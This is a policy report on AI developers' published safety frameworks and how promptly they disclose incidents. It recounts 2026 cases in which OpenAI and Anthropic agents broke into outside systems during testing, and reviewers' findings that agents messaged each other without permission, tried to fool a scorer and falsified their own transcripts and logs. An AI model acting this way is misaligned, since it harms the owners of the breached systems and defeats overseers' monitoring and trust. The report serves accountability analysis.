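On 18 November, California published recommendations that would fix several of these weaknesses. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

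Licensed outside organisations would test the models and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then depend less on developers' own summaries. After each emergency shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

The Legislature would have to pass these proposals before they became law, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", so at least some of the proposals have a good chance of passing.

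The recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk. Their co-authors argue that once the state has accredited auditors to test for catastrophes, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms. That may well be right in the long run. But if California adopted all the recommendations tomorrow, a developer whose chatbot had been generating undressed images of strangers could probably still fix the problem in private, with oversight only from Apple.

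## Do developers keep the safety commitments they publish?

Developers have broken some of the safety commitments they published and weakened others. They may have kept many of the rest, but outsiders seldom have the evidence to confirm it. Publishing commitments makes some failures easy to spot. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, readers of its framework could see that it had not shared test results as promised. Nobody outside the two companies can similarly check whether xAI kept its promises to Apple.

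Four studies bear on this question. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for published evidence that companies had done what they told the US government they would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) graded the text of companies' safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose overall about their main models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies on their safety practices and on some of the harm their products had done.

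| Study | Sample | Overall result | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%, from 13% to 83% | Did not sign the commitments |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, from 8% to 34% | 16% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Average 40 out of 100, from 14 to 95 | 14 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, 7 reviewers | Grades from F to C+ | F |

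All four assessments rely mainly on what companies chose to publish. A company can therefore lose points because it didn't report keeping a promise, or gain points for a published promise that it doesn't keep.

### Published evidence and actual conduct

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights, label AI-generated images and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. OpenAI got 25 points, the average was 16, and Apple got 4.

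A year before it judged xAI's moderation plan, Apple had published less evidence of keeping its own AI commitments than any other signatory. It received no credit for labelling AI-generated images and audio, although it makes models that produce both. But Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had had more than 15 months.

A company that scored no points for a commitment may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might sensibly decline to describe it. Protecting model weights was the worst-scoring commitment, and at least ten of the 16 companies showed no evidence of keeping it. Palantir may be an eleventh. The paper lists it among the companies with no points but gives it full marks, the best score of any company, in the detailed results, which is why the average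 for this commitment is 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another.

High scores can mislead as well. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got credit because they had no models that made either. The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, compared with about half expected by chance. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

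Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices were already closer to the commitments.

One proposal is that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it without the commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions on them. A company could still make false claims on such a page, but outsiders would have specific claims to investigate.

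### Promises too vague to break

Some promises are clear enough that anyone can check them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies did, and Stelling and colleagues name six that had promised to and had not, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Being named did not lead Mistral or Zhipu to keep the promise. More than two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

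The contents of the frameworks are much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, compared the frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, such as whether the developer defines how much risk it will accept. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the developer "may consider" something. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent.

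The standard is deliberately demanding, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company is 18 percent safe. A more useful figure is 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had already published on each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more by copying existing provisions. But some of the best provisions come from companies with less capable models, and these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

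The most common fault is wording vague enough to fit almost any outcome. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing development, and describe intolerable risks with words like "severe" without defining them. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for others to hold companies to account.

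Scoring the text of commitments doesn't show whether a developer keeps them. xAI shared the highest score, 75 percent, for its commitments to tell the public about risks, but according to the same paper it had released Grok 4 without a system card. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The White House commitments were vaguer still. One was to work on "protecting children". The text did not say what would be enough, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for partnering with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues came to doubt whether such broad commitments mean much. If xAI had signed, it could have pointed to a similar partnership while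 Grok was making sexualised images of children.

The White House did better in 2024 with separate voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their different platforms. A public promise written for one company's product would be the natural counterpart to whatever Apple got from xAI in private.

### xAI's changing frameworks

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that contained specific limits on its models' capabilities. It also committed xAI to having outside red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test its safeguards. In July the company released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. In August xAI published the final framework without those limits. It had also changed "would" to "may" in several places, and a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately had become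 a statement that it "may notify" them.

The timing looks bad because the limits disappeared just after a model had exceeded them. xAI could reply that the February text was only a draft, and that companies publish drafts to revise them. Either way, critics could compare the two versions and ask about the change.

The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 30 December, two days before California's law took effect and just as the flood of sexualised images on X was beginning. It set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

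- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

These are specific promises, and the second is easier to check than the first. MASK is a published test that outsiders can run on Grok themselves, while the biology and chemistry questions belong to an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But neither condition asks for much. A model that lied 49 percent of the time under pressure would have passed. And if a restricted question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through on each attempt, someone who asked it 14 times would be more likely than not to get an answer. (The failures might instead cluster on a few questions, in which case repeated attempts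 would help less with the others.)

The December framework also presented X as a place where xAI could watch how people used Grok and respond rapidly to risks. The images then spread publicly on X for about two weeks before xAI imposed its stronger restrictions. xAI could argue that this did not break its promise, because it had promised to look out only for risks "of the kind contemplated" in the framework, which was mainly about catastrophes. xAI had also said that it trained its public models to refuse requests that showed a clear intent to commit a crime posing a risk of severe harm to others. Requests for sexual images of children should fall under that policy. However, xAI had promised only to train and instruct its models to refuse such requests, and a model may still comply with them despite that training and instruction.

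xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, names four main areas of risk. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means a model influencing people in ways that cause large-scale harm, and has nothing to do with altering photographs. The document doesn't mention sexual images anywhere. It does say that severe harms may affect fundamental rights and that xAI may identify other risks, so the company could bring the images within the framework if it chose to.

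The June version is an improvement in some respects. xAI now says it will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. It also treats cyberattacks as a core risk and trains its models specifically to refuse to help with them, whereas in December it relied on its general refusal policy. But xAI has removed both numerical conditions, although it said in December that it planned to add more. It has also removed the names of the tests and a list of the kinds of information it might publish, which had included test results and reviews of how well it was following its own framework.

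xAI says that after a critical incident it will investigate and, if necessary, act to contain the harm. It "may" temporarily shut the system down and "may" review the incident afterwards. It will send a report to the authorities when the law requires one. The law probably would not have required one for the images in January, so if Grok produced large numbers of them again, xAI could fully comply with this framework without telling the public or any government what had gone wrong.

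### Why promises to pause did not last

xAI was not alone in weakening its framework. Google DeepMind's second framework set one threshold at a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling its pace compared with 2020 to 2024. In the third version the comparison is with "historical rates", and the example of doubling has gone. The second version also named three internal councils with a role in governance, while the third refers to an "appropriate governance function".

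| Framework | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted copies of what it publishes |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Two numerical conditions for releasing a model | The risks must be "acceptable" |
| Google DeepMind, second to third version | The company will update its case that a model is safe | It may do so "if deemed necessary" |
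| Anthropic, version 2.2 to version 3 | Anthropic will pause on its own if it lacks adequate safeguards | No commitment to pause on its own |

A company may have good reason to revise a promise, since it learns more about its models as it builds them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public text. But if the company doesn't explain the change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or just wants more freedom to act.

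In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause unilaterally and published a long account of its reasoning, which Stelling and colleagues cite as an example of how to change a framework openly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was less firm than it sounded even before this change. In the earlier version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if rivals were going ahead without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding only a little to the total risk.

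The argument for an exception like this is that a careful developer that stops alone may achieve very little. Its rivals would still develop the dangerous capability a few months later, and the most careful company would have lost its influence over how others handle it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly notes that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards.

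However, a company is most tempted to drop a safeguard when its rivals are close behind, so an exception for close competition removes the promise when people most need it. Also, if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them. Meta's threshold already applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat, and Google DeepMind now allows itself to consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models. The argument from competition therefore supports binding rules for everyone rather than trust in voluntary pledges.

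According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify. They have not defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it was over. This makes each company harder to hold responsible than it was under a unilateral pledge, because it can keep developing AI and truthfully say that its conditions for a pause have not been met.

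Publication exposed all these retreats, but Anthropic has not yet reversed its own. The institute's reviewers accused the industry of changing its standards after setting them, and in their July report, five months after Anthropic's change, they still asked the company to restore its pledge.

### What does breaking a published promise cost?

Until recently, developers faced few consequences for breaking their safety commitments. The White House commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them, so a company could get good publicity for signing without changing its practices.

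California now fines large developers if they depart from their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine may also encourage developers to promise less and to use vaguer terms. If a developer promises that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and the model answers 1 in 15, the violation is easy to prove. If it promises only that the risk will be "acceptable", its lawyers can dispute what the word means.

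There is no evidence that this is why xAI dropped its numbers. The June framework borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice, so the company may simply have been rewriting the document for European regulators. It also mentions "risk tiers" for each category without setting them out, which suggests that xAI may have more exact limits that it hasn't published. If dropping the numbers was a material change under California's law, xAI had 30 days to publish a justification. A legislature could discourage vagueness by requiring at least one measurable limit for each major risk and letting the developer choose and defend the figure.

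The Future of Life Institute also complains that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. This is slightly harsh on the December framework, because xAI described the two numbers as its criteria for release. But a promise not to release a model above a limit is worth more if the developer also says who checks the result and who can stop the launch. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 10 percent for how it decides whether to go ahead with a model, and gave six of the other companies 75 percent.

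### Do rankings make developers disclose more?

Public scores are one of the few penalties that outsiders can impose, and there is some evidence that they work. Companies averaged 37 out of 100 on the first transparency index, in 2023. For the second, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about their own models, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. The average rose to 58. Some of these disclosures were fairly easy to make, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create its training data. Others revealed facts that companies had previously kept private, such as how much computing power they had used to train a model.

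The average score fell back to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added new companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. Some companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

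The results for individual companies are a better guide. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which the harder criteria could easily explain. The criteria are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which fell from 60 to 31 according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, or for Mistral, which lost 37 points. At least one change had nothing to do with the criteria. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score in 2025 was among the highest.

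Much of the index has little to do with safety. For example, a company can lose points for not describing its data suppliers. xAI's score of 14 therefore shows that it was secretive, but not that it broke its commitments. However, Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters a great deal for safety reports. A model may do well on a test only because it has already seen the questions, so a developer can publish a full system card on the day it promised and still leave readers with a false impression.

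The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues do not establish why, but business customers may insist on knowing what they are buying. If so, a large customer can act as a gatekeeper by pressing developers to publish more, and Apple could have used its power over xAI in the same way. The big developers in the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle, which suggests to the researchers that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one.

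The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading what companies do. Its reviewers considered test results, lawsuits and safety incidents as well as documents, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Between the winter and summer editions of its report, xAI's overall grade fell from D to F and its rank from fourth to seventh of the nine companies. The company got an F for current harms, and the report found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

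Part of xAI's fall may come from the institute's two new indicators this year, on major safety incidents and military use. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff or procedures that the reviewers didn't know about. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Each reviewer could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute did not publish their individual grades. The broad ranking is probably more reliable than the exact scores. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework, among other improvements, so even in this ranking a company can rise partly by adding detail to its written policies.

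The latest published promise is the White House accord that xAI and five other companies signed on 29 September. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a newsletter, lists the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls, set up a team to oversee the controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint a board committee to receive the results. The accord repeats one of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, because the same commitments apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to companies that mainly build models. The signatories will have more evidence about their own safety than before, but none of the four commitments requires them to publish it.

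## What happens when AI incidents are not disclosed promptly?

When a developer is slow to report that its AI has broken into someone's computers, the owner cannot fix the security flaw or check for damage, and other developers have less reason to search their own records for the same problem. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) made by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during training and testing. The agents were running in the companies' own experiments rather than in public apps, so an app store could not have helped. The developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

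### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard | When the public heard | Who revealed it |
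|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents misuse its own research systems | From May | Late May (one team) | OpenAI was the affected party | 5 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | The Australian prime minister |
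| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July | Anthropic |

Of the outside organisations in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed the intrusion without being told. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, acted only after OpenAI emailed it. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends on the developer to report it.

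When Hugging Face announced the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realized from this that it was responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

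### The Medicare delay

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health body, the agent broke into the Medicare portal and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the statistics were aggregated and that the government believes no personal data were taken.

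The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. That delay had three parts:

- For 54 days, OpenAI did not know.
- For the next 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the intrusion but did not tell Services Australia.
- For the last nine days, Services Australia had OpenAI's email but the news had not reached the prime minister's office.

A reporting deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the intrusion could have removed most of the 29-day delay after discovery, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before it.

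The way OpenAI sent its warning also added to the delay. At 2.42 in the morning, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about a "security vulnerability". The agency checks that inbox once a day and saw the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI had missed better opportunities to warn the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known about the intrusion for around three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

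Throughout this time, the portal had a flaw that others could have found. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His figure is rough, but even if the true gap were a week, 29 days would be far too long. There is no public evidence that anyone else got in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor, but OpenAI could not have known in August that its silence would do little harm.

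OpenAI took about two days to publicly disclose the Hugging Face attack and 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion. One explanation is that Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have identified OpenAI anyway, while nobody in Australia was looking for the intrusion. A more charitable explanation is that the Hugging Face attack was much more serious and had only just happened, whereas the Medicare intrusion was old and OpenAI's staff found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Both probably contributed to the difference.

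Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during testing. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Real-time monitoring can explain why OpenAI found that case sooner, but it doesn't explain why the company took a month to send an email about Medicare.

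### What OpenAI's staff knew before July

Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was messaging other agents without permission, and that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. In early July the agents caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident. Its security team fixed some of the faults and told a software supplier about one of them. OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests by 8 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face three days after that date.

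OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the agents had a message board or understand how significant their communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

If those leaders had known what the team observed, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests switched off, and the attack might not have happened. It is less clear that this would have protected Medicare, because the Medicare agent was doing research that plausibly required the internet, and OpenAI may have given it access on purpose.

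This history poses a problem for any law that starts a reporting deadline when the developer "discovers" an incident. OpenAI's team knew part of the story in May, and its leaders understood all of it in late July. If the deadline starts only when senior managers understand the incident, a company gets more time to report when its staff fail to share information. A regulator could instead start the deadline when any team responsible for security or testing records the behaviour. Developers would then have to report some oddities that turned out to be trivial, but a short preliminary notice would be enough for those.

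### How one company's report led another to search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. They stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for months without reading it.

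In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

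This is the clearest case so far of one developer's disclosure leading another to find its own failures. If OpenAI had only apologised privately to Hugging Face, Anthropic would have had no reason to start looking for its own failures that week, and its victims might still not know. A private commitment to an app store likewise gives other developers no reason to check for similar failures.

Public notice also reaches victims the developer cannot identify. Of the 15 systems that ran the malicious software, Anthropic's account describes the owner of only one, a security company. The other owners might recognise what happened to them from a public report, especially since Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of that run.

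Other searches and reports followed. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had also checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This was a different kind of failure, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute may also have planned to report the incident anyway.

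METR has since documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These include agents faking results or acting against their users' intentions, so not all were break-ins.

Even when a developer discloses an incident promptly, it is still interpreting its own mistake. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure to give its models the right aims, and noted that its newest model had behaved best, though it acknowledged that three incidents were too few to show a trend. This explanation may well be correct, but it was also the one most favorable to Anthropic, and outsiders could not check it against the transcripts when Anthropic published it.

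### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

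The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were intent on finding solutions to their test. METR and Redwood also corrected this account slightly, finding that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have removed that goal.

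The reviewers' most worrying finding was that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the examples the reviewers saw were small experiments, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a developer that reconstructs an incident from its agents' transcripts now has to consider whether the agents have altered them. This is a good reason to bring in a second set of investigators early.

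The review covered mainly 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the terms of the review. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, explains in a shorter account with the same title that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and how well OpenAI had investigated. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of when its staff and leaders knew about the problem.

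The review's dates also excluded the Medicare intrusion, which happened in June. OpenAI had already recorded it when the reviewers made their last visit on 15 and 16 August. Ten days later, OpenAI published a long and fairly candid report about Hugging Face, while Services Australia still knew nothing about the Medicare intrusion. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the dates to hide the Medicare case, since it had agreed to the first visit before it found the intrusion. Still, a reader of both reports could easily have thought that the worst incidents were public.

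METR and Redwood took no payment for the investigation, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. To their credit, they also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who did not need an invitation would not have this worry.

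### Which reasons justify a delay?

Developers often say they need time because they do not yet have all the facts. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face shows that a company can say a lot before it has them all. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and then published dated updates. A week later, it clarified that a model it had called "pre-release" was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and reported that agents had used a few accounts on other services. These revisions did no visible harm, and by then Anthropic had already acted on the original statement.

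Developers need some time to check what they find before reporting it. If OpenAI had sent governments every suspicious result from billions of runs, most warnings might have been false alarms, and busy security teams would have learned to ignore them. But Services Australia began validating the Medicare flaw on a Monday and confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had the agent's records, so it should not have needed much longer. Incomplete facts can justify waiting a few days to tell a victim, and perhaps a week or two to tell the public.

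Security is a better reason for leaving out details, as it is with ordinary software flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the software's maker, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected. Both companies still announced what had happened. Security can justify withholding technical details from the public until a flaw is repaired, but never from the system's owner, who has to repair it.

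Telling victims first is the most considerate reason to delay disclosure, and it need not take long. Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday, contacted the affected organisations on the Monday and published on the Thursday. It hadn't managed to reach one of them, so it published without naming any. If it had waited for that organisation to reply, other developers would have learned about the incidents later.

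Victims may also want to delay disclosure. The Australian emails show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. An agency can reasonably ask for a few days to repair its system and prepare answers for the public. But this does not excuse OpenAI's silence in the month before its email, because the agency could not have asked for a delay before it knew about the breach.

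### Would California have heard about these incidents?

California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. The act covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some in which a model deceives its developer. The agent injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion of damage that would count as catastrophic, and nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI to gain access.

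Even if the intrusion had qualified, California's rule would have done little for Australia. OpenAI would have had 15 days from 12 August to send a confidential report to a Californian emergency agency, and Services Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting the threshold. A state official has said that it did not meet it, and he was clearly right on the tests of injury and damage. It is harder to say whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. They falsified parts of their own transcripts and tried to alter logs, which sounds a lot like what the act describes.

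OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that their successful falsifications were trivial. The act also requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack probably still falls outside the definition, but a lawyer could make a respectable case that it qualifies. Much of the evidence for that case comes from METR and Redwood, so a regulator that had read only OpenAI's first statement would have had little reason to ask whether the attack qualified.

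### What parliaments and regulators did next

On 20 August, Australia's parliament set up a committee to study the risks of AI and whether existing law is adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion, one of the best examples for the inquiry, but the committee's members had no way of knowing about it.

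The committee could ask about the case once the prime minister had made it public. On 29 September, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised and would send Kwon to give evidence. At the October hearing, he conceded that OpenAI's response had not been good enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Besides serving the public, such a law would serve the companies' own interests, because at present a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than a rival that never searched.

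On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Some news reports nevertheless said that Australia would now make developers report incidents like the Medicare case immediately.

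The Australian government seems serious about legislating. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and said that national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the authorities. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the duties under consideration include reporting incidents promptly, publishing safety frameworks and allowing independent assessments of models.

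Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This would give developers a reason to come forward, but its value depends on a deadline that the government has not yet set. If the deadline were a month after discovery, OpenAI's conduct over Medicare would have counted as timely.

OpenAI is unlikely to be punished in Australia. The federal police told the committee that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Elsewhere, the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and California is suing the company over its agents' attacks.

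The Australian government has also been selective about disclosure. It published the review's recommendations but not its findings. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. They revealed that the news had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

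## Does publicity improve safety in other industries?

Publicity has made some workplaces and mines safer, but the best-known example, the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, may not have prevented any illness. The AI cases are too few and too recent to show whether disclosure makes developers more careful. Other industries have years of inspection and injury records, but the effect of publicity is still hard to isolate because employers named in the newspaper for safety violations have usually been inspected and fined as well.

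### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this rule to separate the effect of publicity from that of inspections. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but where the cutoff was $40,000, only the first got a press release. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had little chance to aim for a fine just below it.

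According to Johnson's 2017 draft, a press release about one facility led to 73 percent fewer violations at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres. OSHA also carried out fewer inspections in response to serious accidents at those facilities, which suggests that employers made the work safer and did not only prepare for inspections. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, inspectors who return to a facility after an inspection typically find 48 percent fewer violations there, a smaller drop than a press release produced at neighbouring facilities.

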